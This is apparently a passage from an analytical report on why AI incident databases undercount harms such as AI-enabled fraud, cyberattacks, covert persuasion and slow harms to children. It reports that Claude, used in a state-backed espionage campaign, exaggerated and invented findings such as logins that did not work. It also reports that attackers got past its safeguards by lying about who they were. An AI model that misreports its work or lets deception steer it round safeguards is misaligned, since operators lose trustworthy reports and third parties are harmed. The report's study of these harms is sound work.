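| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Invented or false statements (56) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Questionable collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Uses the developer had not anticipated (6) |

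The shares add up to more than 100% because some incidents had several causes. When a lawyer files a brief full of invented cases, for instance, the software has made an error and the lawyer has failed to check it. But malicious use alone occurs in 40% of the incidents, more than any of the technical problems. (The study calls it a "failure mode", although in most such cases the failure lies in the user's conduct and not in the system.)

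In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, Velázquez and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most were not malicious. The Carnegie Mellon researchers attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to produce something that harms a stranger. Their explanation is plausible and fits the trend in the tracker. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

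The study's sample favours incidents that attract publicity. The researchers warn that deepfake impersonations may be over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand, while people who secretly use generative AI at school or work have good reason not to report it. The finding therefore applies only to reported incidents, but it is still strong evidence that people can be recorded as victims of AI without ever having used an AI product.

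### The misuse that does not show

Most of the misuse in these databases is of a kind people can see or hear. In the generative AI study, malicious use was the most common problem for images, audio and video. For text, which accounted for 219 of the 499 incidents, the most common problem was false statements. Chatbots make many errors, and their safeguards may stop some crimes, which could explain part of the difference. But a deepfake of a famous person can be exposed when that person denies making the video, while a victim who receives a fluent message from a fraudster has little reason to suspect a machine wrote it.

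Computer break-ins are rarer still in the records. Of the 283 incidents that AIID's page lists under malicious use, 193 concern fraud and targeted manipulation, 84 concern disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns, and six concern cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Anthropic's data for Verizon covered hundreds of malicious actors, most of whom presumably never made the news. The comparison is loose, because an actor is not an incident and some of their attacks will have failed. Even so, it is hard to believe that six cases reflect the extent of AI's use in cybercrime.

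Diffuse harms barely appear in the records. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, an earlier version of the tracker, AIID had no more than three incidents of socioeconomic or environmental harm in any year. The initiative's *Harm Severity* page shows only one incident in the database scoring above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. In the generative AI study, the physical and human resources used to train and run models contributed to three of 499 incidents. The researchers chose not to guess whether a present harm, such as a copyright violation, might add up to a larger one, such as the devaluation of artists' work.

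Economic harms seem to be getting easier to record. Atherton placed five incidents from the summer batch under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. One concerns software that allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices, which would have cost each driver a little at every visit. This could become an incident because someone alleged that a particular product was used in a particular scheme. There would be no such allegation for a general rise in prices caused by many competing algorithms.

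AIM includes economic harm more readily. In November 2026 it listed as an incident a plan by the German software company SAP to cut at least 10,000 jobs as it reorganised around AI. SAP was still considering the cuts, so "hazard" might have been more accurate. The next day AIM listed a bank's forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs worldwide, this time as a hazard. Announcements prompted both entries, which could not show how many people had already failed to find work because an employer was using AI instead.

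### Why the counts cannot settle it

Each of these totals is the number of harms in the world multiplied by the chance that a harm reaches the database, and both are unknown. Suppose a database recorded 50 frauds in one year and 400 in a later year. The first row of this table shows one combination that gives 50, and the other three rows show combinations that give 400.

| AI-enabled frauds in the world | Chance of being recorded | Frauds in the database |
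|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 80,000 | 0.5% | 400 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| 160,000 | 0.25% | 400 |

In the second row, fraud has grown eightfold. In the third it has only doubled, but journalists or editors have become four times as likely to pick up a case. In the fourth it has grown 16-fold, but better voice clones have made victims half as likely to realise that AI was involved. The database would show the same eightfold rise in all three rows, so the real eightfold rise in AIID's reports of malicious use is compatible with any of them. Comparisons between categories have the same problem.

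Entries also vary widely in how much they cover. One AIM entry from November 2026 covers a surge in South Korean data breaches, to more than 1,000 in ten months, that was attributed to AI-driven hacking. Another covers over 2,500 AI-generated or manipulated items that circulated during Brazil's elections, including more than 1,100 deepfakes. When users had xAI's chatbot Grok sexualise pictures of real women and minors, by one estimate it produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single malfunction entry can also cover many people. AIID has one entry for the more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. A count of entries therefore cannot show which kind of harm has more victims, even where incidents are recorded well.

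Outside information could in principle correct the count for fraud. If analysts knew from a survey that one AI-enabled fraud in 200 reached the database, they could multiply the recorded cases by 200 to estimate the total. This does not work for a harm that has no chance of being recorded, because any multiple of zero is zero. A slow decline in students' writing would leave no incident in AIID whether it affected a thousand students or a hundred million.

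## Harms that work by making things cheaper for others

The caller in the Indore fraud may have used a voice generator to save effort, or may have needed it to attempt the crime at all. Either way, the software made the fraud easier, and most enabling harm works like this. A criminal who is only after money will attempt a crime if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Committing a crime takes time and skill and carries a risk of punishment. A tool that reduces any of these makes some crimes worth attempting that were not worth it before, even if it does nothing that a skilled person couldn't do.

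### A worked example

Suppose a gang has a million people's phone numbers and a good idea of how much it could steal from each. The amounts are spread evenly from $0 to $500, and one call in a hundred succeeds. If the gang has to pay a talented mimic $4 a call, it profits on average only by calling people who could lose more than $400, because 1% of $400 is $4. There are 200,000 such people, so the gang calls them all and robs 2,000 of them.

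A voice generator then cuts the cost to $1 a call. The gang can now profit from calling anyone who could lose more than $100, so it makes 800,000 calls and robs 8,000 people. The generator works perfectly on every call, but it accounts for 6,000 of the 8,000 cases, an attributable fraction of 75%, since 2,000 people would have lost money anyway.

With N people, a success rate of p, a cost of c and a largest possible gain of M, the general formula is

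victims = N × (p − c/M)

With the gang's figures, this comes to 10,000 − 2,000c, so each dollar off the cost adds 2,000 victims.

Judging cases one at a time can miss the harm when the saving is smaller. If the generator cuts the cost only to $3.20, the gang makes 360,000 calls and robs 3,600 people. That is 1,600 more than before, but the attributable fraction is only 44%. An investigator who knows nothing else about a victim should conclude that the gang would probably have robbed that person anyway. This holds for every victim, so a strict version of the but-for test in the EU's draft guidance would reject all 3,600 cases, including the 1,600 that the generator caused. A randomly chosen case is more likely than not to be due to the generator only if the cost falls below $3.

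An investigator who knew the gang's costs could do better, because anyone with less than $400 to lose wasn't worth calling before calls became cheaper. But police rarely have a criminal's accounts. The extra victims are also the least likely to attract attention, because they lose less. When calls cost $1, the 2,000 people the gang would have robbed anyway lose an average of $450 each, and the other 6,000 lose an average of $250.

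Real criminals don't know their success rate this precisely, and people grow warier as fraudulent calls become more common. Both facts would change the numbers, but criminals would still usually make more attempts if each one cost less.

### More attempts, more offenders, higher success, larger scale

A tool can add victims without making each attempt cheaper. The table starts each time from the original $4 calls and changes one thing.

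| What the tool changes | Calls | People robbed | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts: a call costs $1 | 800,000 | 8,000 | 75% |
| More offenders: a second gang with no mimic can start calling another million people | 400,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Higher success: 2% of calls succeed | 600,000 | 12,000 | 83% |
| Larger scale: translation software lets the gang reach five million people | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 80% |

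Doubling the success rate does more damage here than cutting the cost by three-quarters, because the existing calls bring in more money and another 400,000 become worth making. Cheaper calls may also draw other people into the trade by raising profits. At $4 a call, the gang spends $800,000 to take $900,000, a profit of $100,000. At $1 a call, it spends the same amount and takes $2.4 million, a profit of $1.6 million.

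The four effects leave different traces. Cheaper calls increase the number of failures (from 198,000 to 792,000 in the example), while a better imitation increases the share of calls that succeed. Incident databases mostly record successes, so an editor who saw only the victims could not tell which of the four effects had occurred.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

The best-documented case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

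It estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At one stage, the model worked for one to four hours while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. If skilled labour is the main cost of espionage, this makes an attempt much cheaper.

Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from its own usage records. At peak times, requests came several times a second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. The model also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader. This is strong evidence that Claude did most of the work, but it doesn't show what the group would have done without Claude. The group was well resourced and relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, so it could presumably have hired more people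 to run them. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

The campaign is good evidence that AI can increase the scale of attacks, because the model worked on several targets at once. It is weaker evidence that AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, since nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have broken into. Anthropic also warns that less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks of this kind, which would increase the number of attackers. This campaign is not an example of that, because a professional group with state backing ran it.

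Under AIID's rules, the whole campaign would normally be one incident. Editors could add a record for each break-in that someone had documented independently, but Anthropic did not name the victims. AIM would probably split the story into several entries if newspapers kept covering it. The count is even less certain for a later Anthropic report, *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 numbered groups under that report, and an editor could reasonably record it as one incident or dozens.

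### Britain's "marked rise"

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The article gives no figure for the rise. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using software in which AI agents operate hacking tools. Developers originally built this software for authorised security tests.

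The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting only familiar kinds of weakness, with tools that gave them no capability they would otherwise lack. This is what one would expect if AI mainly makes attacks cheaper, so it does not show that AI made little difference. According to the agency, AI agents work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and are cheap to run in large numbers. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing the attackers' goals.

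It is less clear that total attacks rose along with those that used AI. By late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but cyberattacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that, at the beginning of November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being discovered.

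The simplest explanation is that victims take time to discover and report a break-in. But attackers may also have switched to AI without attacking much more often. If the gang in the example replaced its mimic with a generator that also cost $4 a call and fooled no more people, the number of AI-assisted frauds would rise from zero to 2,000, but the total would stay at 2,000. So a rise in attacks that involve AI doesn't by itself show that AI is causing more attacks.

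The NCSC probably has good grounds for saying that AI was involved, because the software is "noisy" and easy for defenders to detect, although quieter attacks could escape notice. AIID could record a specific attack as an incident, such as the October break-in at the European Commission, in which the attackers reportedly used this kind of software. The "marked rise" is an aggregate claim, so AIID's editors would probably file it as an issue, if they recorded it at all. AIM could list the announcement as an incident or a hazard, but the entry would not show how many organisations the attackers had reached.

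### Japan's 830 reports

Japan has actual figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission published the number of reports caused by unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026):

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
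| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and more than nine times April's. The 2,094 reports since April exceeded the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

The commission's table has no column for AI. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considered it highly likely that the attackers had used AI to study targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). It based this on their behavior. They probed public web systems exhaustively and, once inside, found and stole personal data fairly quickly. Experts from three security firms had already concluded that AI misuse was harder to deny than to accept, according to Inoue's *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* (2026). But conventional software can also scan many websites automatically,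 so this behavior is less conclusive evidence than Anthropic's logs.

The number of reports may also have risen faster than the number of attacks, because a company and the contractor it entrusts with personal data may both report the same leak. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey in which 52 of November's 237 data breaches came through providers of business cloud services, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer. One attack that month led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If every one of those companies had reported it, the attack would have produced more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October.

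That attack came too late to explain October's figures, and most of the breaches in the survey did not come through such providers. The survey also links the targeting of these providers to advances in AI, so the two explanations overlap. If AI makes it easier to find the weak point in a shared service, one attack can harm thousands of organisations.

Publicity could also have increased the number of reports. A minister warned the public about the leaks on 6 October, and three days later the government told companies to manage their web systems and data properly. Some companies may have checked their systems and found older break-ins, which they had to report within days. But double reporting and publicity are unlikely to explain all of a fivefold rise, especially as the number had been climbing since July. Attacks probably did surge, and AI probably contributed, but the figures cannot show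 how much.

The total could be too low because it leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. The figure of 260 million people whose data leaked, however, counts many people more than once, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

These reports would be difficult to turn into AIID incidents, because the judgement that attackers probably used AI covers the whole wave and does not identify the companies they used it against. Xinhua's examples include an airline, a video game publisher and a university, but it gives the cause only as unauthorised access. Most of the 830 reports could therefore produce no AIID entry, even if attackers used AI in nearly all of the cases. AIM could record the surge as one entry, as it did with South Korea's, or as several.

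### Fraud

Fraud is the most obvious application of the cost model, but the evidence that AI has increased fraud is weaker. The FBI began counting complaints that mention AI only in 2025, so its count cannot yet show a rise. The count also depends on what victims noticed or suspected, so a higher number next year may only mean that people have become quicker to suspect AI.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether several AI harms were becoming more common relative to exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. They concluded that they could not tell from the available data for deepfake scams or cyberattacks, because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the measure of exposure, which they call "a rather weak denominator". They would have preferred to use the number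 of people criminals had targeted.

In the example, when the cost of a call falls from $4 to $1, the number of victims per million residents rises from 2,000 to 8,000. The number per million people called stays at 10,000, because the fraudsters make more calls but each call is no more likely to succeed. An analyst who used only the first measure might recommend teaching people to recognise cloned voices, even though the increase came from the number of calls. Estimating how many attacks take place requires data from outside the incident databases.

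Both databases contain many records of fraud, but one record can cover thousands of victims, so a tool that let a syndicate double its number of victims might not add any records.

### Would other tools have done as well?

Sceptics can object that criminals had other tools. In the worked example, the attributable fraction was 75% because the alternative to a $1 voice generator was a $4 mimic. Suppose the gang could instead have used recorded messages and cheap callers at $1.50 an attempt, with the same success rate. It would have robbed 7,000 people without the generator, so the generator would account for only 1,000 of the 8,000 cases, or 12.5%. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a tool adds beyond what people could do with existing tools.

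The objection is weaker if the substitutes have long been available. A gang that could get the same results from a substitute for $1.50 had no reason to keep paying a mimic $4. If its calls suddenly multiplied when voice generators arrived, the substitutes were probably more expensive or less effective, or the gang had not known about them. The amount of crime before a tool appeared already reflects the substitutes that criminals were using then. Cases in which several new tools arrive together are harder to judge.

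The answer also depends on whether the question is about AI in general or one company's product. If a rival voice generator cost $1.10 a call, removing the $1 product would save only 200 of the 8,000 victims, or 2.5%. Each company could truthfully say its product made little difference, even though the two products together made a large one.

The espionage campaign shows how hard such arguments are to settle. The hackers' tools were ordinary, and their sponsors could probably have afforded more staff. But the group would have had little reason to build a system around a model that invented results if hiring more staff had been just as attractive. Claude most likely enabled more attacks than the group would otherwise have attempted, but there is no basis for saying how many of the successful break-ins would have happened anyway.

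### What defenders gain

AI also helps people defend computer systems. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to hackers also make it essential for defence, and says its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the campaign. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, has said that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". Martin reports that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

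Incident databases don't record break-ins that were prevented because someone fixed the flaw in time. Mengesha and colleagues write that a full analysis should count net harm, subtracting the harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes. The number of AI-assisted attacks could in principle rise while the total number of successful attacks falls.

Suppose calls cost $1 but AI also helps banks stop more of the payments. In the cost model, the success rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.4% to bring the number of victims back to 2,000. The gang would then rob only 800 of the people with more than $400 to lose, down from 2,000, but it would also rob 1,200 people whom it would previously have left alone. AI would have harmed those 1,200 people without increasing the total number of victims.

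For now, British officials do not expect AI's benefits to cyber defenders to cancel out its benefits to attackers. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so AI-assisted attacks are likely to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says defenders can still do much to benefit from AI agents, even though they cannot use them as attackers do.

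Better use of older defences would also help, since the NCSC says that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. But blaming a careless company does not reduce AI's share of the harm, because a break-in can have two necessary causes. If the attacker would not have found a forgotten password without AI, and the company would have been safe had it deleted the password, each cause accounts for the whole harm.

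### Exaggerated and hidden use

Some reports of AI use may be exaggerated. Security firms benefit when customers worry about new threats, and a company that has lost its customers' data would rather blame an advanced attacker than its own neglected server. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its models as powerful and useful for defence. However, Anthropic admits in its report that the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were, and that Claude gave them false information. A company concerned only with promoting its product would probably have left out at least the second admission.

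AI use may also go unnoticed. The NCSC says attackers are using cheap open models or getting illegal access to commercial models through resellers. Matias and Zhang note that open models make incidents harder for developers to observe. Investigators may therefore have to infer AI's role from the traces it leaves on the victim's network. Martin reports the NCSC's warning that attackers may not remain so easy to detect if future software puts more emphasis on stealth. A fall in the number of attacks known to involve AI could then mean that attackers had become better at hiding it.

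## Harms with no single event to report

An investigator might still reconstruct a cyberattack that nobody traced to AI, because it happened to a particular organisation on a particular day. A diffuse harm may leave no such event to reconstruct. It can build up in one person, such as a teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot over several months. It can be too small for anyone to notice, like a slight push on the opinions of millions of voters. It can also appear only in population statistics, where the trend is obvious but nobody can say which people AI affected.

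### Slow harm to one person

The 1,331 cases in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* give a good idea of which harms to children become public. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. The paper included a case only if it was "a discrete event or episode" made public through credible reporting, AI was materially involved, and at least one person affected was under 18.

After a pilot, two members of the team independently coded the remaining cases and then settled their disagreements. For each case, they recorded at most one harm to an individual child, at most one to the wider population, and the failure closest to the harm. On a random sample of 150 cases, their initial agreement was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, where 1 is perfect. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the researchers call their findings about failures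 provisional.

The largest category of harm to individual children, with 475 cases, concerned dignity and how AI depicts children. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation made up 447 of these, a third of the whole collection. Psychological harms came next with 409 cases, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use. Most cases in this collection were not caused by malfunctions either. Technical failures of the model were the closest cause in only 196 cases, or 15%. In 779, the problem was how people had designed, deployed or supervised the product. For example, Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with minors, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

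However, the researchers warn against concluding that sexualisation is a bigger problem than dependency or subtle persuasion, which "accumulate privately". They infer from how reporting works that such harms are under-counted. They had no separate measure of dependency, and a collection limited to discrete events or episodes cannot show how much it leaves out. But the empty categories in their coding scheme suggest that they are right. The scheme had categories for desensitisation and for the erosion of trust in public information, and none of the 1,331 cases was coded under either. Some cases may have involved these harms as well as the more obvious one that the researchers coded, but creating a category for a slow harm was evidently not enough to get it recorded.

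One of the study's worked examples shows how a slow harm can enter the records. A 14-year-old boy formed an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life and recorded the attachment only under the cause, as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design. If he had lived but lost touch with his friends, his case would have been much less likely to make the news. The researchers add that no single message in such a relationship needs to be unsafe, so safety tests that check one output at a time can miss the problem too.

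Harm can also build up slowly in institutions. Environmental writers use the term "slow violence" for damage so gradual and scattered that few people think of it as violence. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, argues that AI does this kind of damage at three levels. First, people become less able to understand the systems that harm them or to hold anyone responsible, even though human rights were meant to help them do so. Second, AI begins to undermine the original reasons for particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought. Third, even appealing to human dignity, the idea on which the other rights rest, does not resolve some of the new problems.

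In *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations* (2022), Teo argued that AI harms fit human rights law badly because of how noticeable they are, how long they take and how they come about. Incident databases have trouble with the same three things. Teo's argument is conceptual and does not measure how far any right has weakened. But if it is correct, counting violations could be misleading, because people who cannot tell what harmed them do not complain. Recorded violations could then fall as the damage got worse.

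### A shift too small for anyone to notice

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were easy to notice and report. A company that wanted to change opinions quietly would have its chatbot raise the subject only when it fit the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this would work.

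The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the covert group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

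| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

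A shift of 1 percentage point could decide a vote. If ten million people vote in a referendum and a chatbot moves 1% of them (100,000 people) from no to yes, a measure that would have lost with 49.5% of the vote would pass with 50.5%. Velez and colleagues write that effects of this size "could matter in a close election".

No database could record those 100,000 people as cases, because each of them would remember making up their own mind. Even the researchers, who controlled the chatbot and surveyed everyone repeatedly, could not have named the people it had swayed. About 1,150 members of the covert group completed the final survey, so 1 percentage point is roughly a dozen people, and only a comparison with the other groups suggests that anyone in that dozen was swayed.

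A leak could still create an event to report. If an employee revealed that a company had secretly told its chatbot to take sides in a referendum, AIID's editors might well accept the campaign as a single incident. The record would describe what the company did but show little about how many votes the chatbot changed, if any.

The experiment also gives a reason not to assume that an unrecorded harm is large. Applying the 21-point result to everyone who uses chatbots would overstate the effect on an election, because many people would never encounter the argument. After five weeks of ordinary use, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics for conversation, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument.

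The argument had only a small effect on people who encountered it, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they didn't change their minds any more. Seven surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. The covert group also became slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it, so a company that argued harder would risk losing users.

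The experiment covered only one issue, which the researchers chose partly because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. However, they only gave the chatbot an instruction, whereas a determined company could train a model specifically to persuade. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and it would take about seven times as many participants for an estimate of that size to clearly differ from zero. The shift across all three questions was only just statistically significant. A journalist could not detect an effect that a controlled experiment of this size can barely detect.

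### A trend in a population's figures

US enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. The figures are preliminary, and the center does not say what caused the fall.

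Journalists have been more willing to name a cause. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that enrolment in four-year computer science degrees rose 56% between 2018 and 2024, then fell 11% in 2025. It attributes the fall to school students who concluded, after ChatGPT's launch and a series of job cuts at technology companies, that AI would soon do much of the coding. This explanation is plausible, since a Goldman Sachs analysis of where graduates of more than 180 subjects work, reported by Fortune (2026), places computer science among the subjects whose graduates AI is most likely to displace.

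But AI is not the only explanation. Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found that computer science's share of enrolment fell in 2025–26 for the first time in about two decades. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* lists the five possible causes he gives:

- a weaker job market for junior developers;
- doubts about the value of the degree;
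- weaker preparation in mathematics;
- demographic changes linked to immigration;
- the rise of data science.

Light's data cannot separate these causes, and AI may be partly responsible for the first two. Some of the missing students have moved to a neighbouring subject. Slashdot's *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering* quotes Clearinghouse figures showing that data science and data analytics had more than 35,000 students in autumn 2025, up from a few hundred in 2020. According to Government Technology, the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that changes to its entry requirements, made because places were limited, could also have affected its numbers. For graduate students, The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions affordability and new limits on federal loans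 alongside uncertainty about AI.

The little evidence available from students suggests that AI has had little effect on enrolment in computing. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 79% of about 80 high-school students said that generative AI had not affected their decision about studying computing. It had influenced 11% positively and 10% negatively, by their own account, which would leave total enrolment almost unchanged. However, the sample is small, and the students answered at least a year before the 2026 figures appeared.

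An AIID editor who tried to enter the enrolment decline as an incident would soon get stuck. The figures are good evidence of a fall, but there is no specific event or identifiable AI system to record. Some students may have been reacting to newspaper predictions about AI rather than to anything a system did. It also isn't clear that there was a harm, since a student who chose nursing over programming may be better off.

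Even if researchers knew AI's exact share of the decline, they could not identify the people affected. Suppose a college has 100 fewer computer science students than before, and 40 of the missing students stayed away because of AI. The attributable fraction is 40%, but nobody can tell which 40 they were, and the college has no record of most of them because they never enrolled.

Personal stories do not help much either. MarketWatch interviewed a woman who graduated in computer science in 2026, owes $96,000 and works as a fast-food cashier while she looks for a web developer job. She is identifiable and in real difficulty, but no one can say whether she would have found one without AI.

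### Leaving these harms to social science

A reasonable objection is that incident databases were never meant to record harms like these, just as an archive of air crashes isn't meant to show how cheap flights have changed where people fly. Social scientists already have better tools for such questions, including surveys, official statistics and randomised experiments. Velez and colleagues could measure covert persuasion because they had a comparison group, which incident reports could not have provided. If database editors admitted every trend that a newspaper blamed on AI, their counts would partly measure which theories were popular with journalists.

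The objection is convincing for shifts that nobody notices and for trends in national figures, but weaker for slow harm to one person. When a teenager depends on a chatbot, the victim and the product are both identifiable, and a complete log of the conversations may exist. Such a case mainly lacks a date, and AIID's rules already let editors use the date of the first known harm. A doctor or parent could report a well-documented case of dependency without waiting for a death or a lawsuit.

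The objection also depends on social scientists studying the harms that databases leave out. Mengesha and colleagues note that specialised monitoring tends to be more representative than databases built from news, but does not exist for every type of harm. Researchers cannot repeat the persuasion experiment for every opinion a chatbot might influence, because it required a purpose-built chatbot, a grant and thousands of paid participants to measure opinion on a single policy in three American states.

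The databases don't clearly exclude harms that have no single event. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "circumstance" and a "series of events", and MIT's classification of AIID's records has a domain for socioeconomic harm, though few incidents fall under it. If databases are going to leave such harms to social scientists, their maintainers should say so next to the incident count.

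## How other safety systems record indirect causes

Medicines, guns and staircases can injure people without malfunctioning, and regulators have counted some of those injuries for decades. Their rules differ mainly in how close a link they require between the product and the harm. This table lists the rules roughly from the closest required link to the loosest.

| System | What puts a case on record | Must the product fail? | Main omission |
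|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical device rules | A fault, a confusing design, poor instructions or a side effect that may have led to serious harm | Usually, but side effects are an exception | Deliberate misuse |
| US aviation investigations | An accident, whose causes investigators settle afterwards | No | Suspected crimes, which go to the FBI |
| US order on automated driving | A crash during or soon after use of the system | No | Crashes the company never hears about |
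| US hospital sample of product injuries | An emergency patient whose injury involved a consumer product | No | Most assaults |
| Drug-safety reporting | Someone's suspicion that a drug caused a reaction | No | Reactions that nobody suspects |
| US gun tracing | A gun that police suspect someone used in a crime | No | Guns that police don't recover or trace |

### Medical devices

EU law defines a medical device incident as a malfunction or deterioration, a user error caused by the device's design, inadequate information from the manufacturer, or an undesirable side effect. The manufacturer must report an incident that led, or might have led, to death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious public health threat.

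The causal test for reporting medical device incidents is easy to meet. According to *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), guidance from the MDCG, a group representing EU member states, a manufacturer must report an incident unless it can reasonably exclude the device as a contributory cause. If it is unsure, it must still report. By contrast, the test in the draft guidance on the EU AI Act is whether the harm would, at least probably, not have occurred without the AI system.

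"Indirect harm" means much the same in both sets of guidance. MDCG's examples include a misdiagnosis, a delayed treatment and a transfusion of the wrong material, and in each, the harm occurs through a medical decision. The group added a question about indirect harm from diagnostic tests in November 2024 (Al-Faruque, 2024, *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance to comply with MDR/IVDR*).

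Side effects are the one category in which the device works as intended, as when a patient is allergic to the nickel in an implant. Manufacturers do not report each case of an expected side effect. Instead, they must estimate in advance how often it will occur and tell the authorities if its frequency or severity rises significantly. A similar duty could suit an AI product that criminals are known to use, because the provider would report a rise in misuse without having to investigate every crime.

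Device rules treat misuse differently. Manufacturers only have to document users' mistakes through inattention and "abnormal use", meaning a deliberate violation of the device's intended use that the manufacturer could not reasonably have prevented through design. MDCG points out that a manufacturer may discover systematic misuse in these files, but the authorities will not normally see it. In an exception to the emphasis on faults and side effects, MDCG lists a cyberattack related to life-saving devices as an example of a serious public health threat.

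### Aviation's contributing factors

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and some serious accidents on roads and railways. It normally names a probable cause and lists contributing factors. This allows it to record both a person's mistake and the circumstances that made the mistake likely.

The National Transportation Safety Board's report on the 2018 Uber crash lists the probable cause separately from contributing factors. The probable cause was that the safety driver was looking at a phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of safety drivers, the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An AI incident record with the same two fields could name a fraudster as the cause and a voice generator as a contributing factor. Classifiers using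 MIT's scheme, by contrast, must choose between a human and an AI as the main cause.

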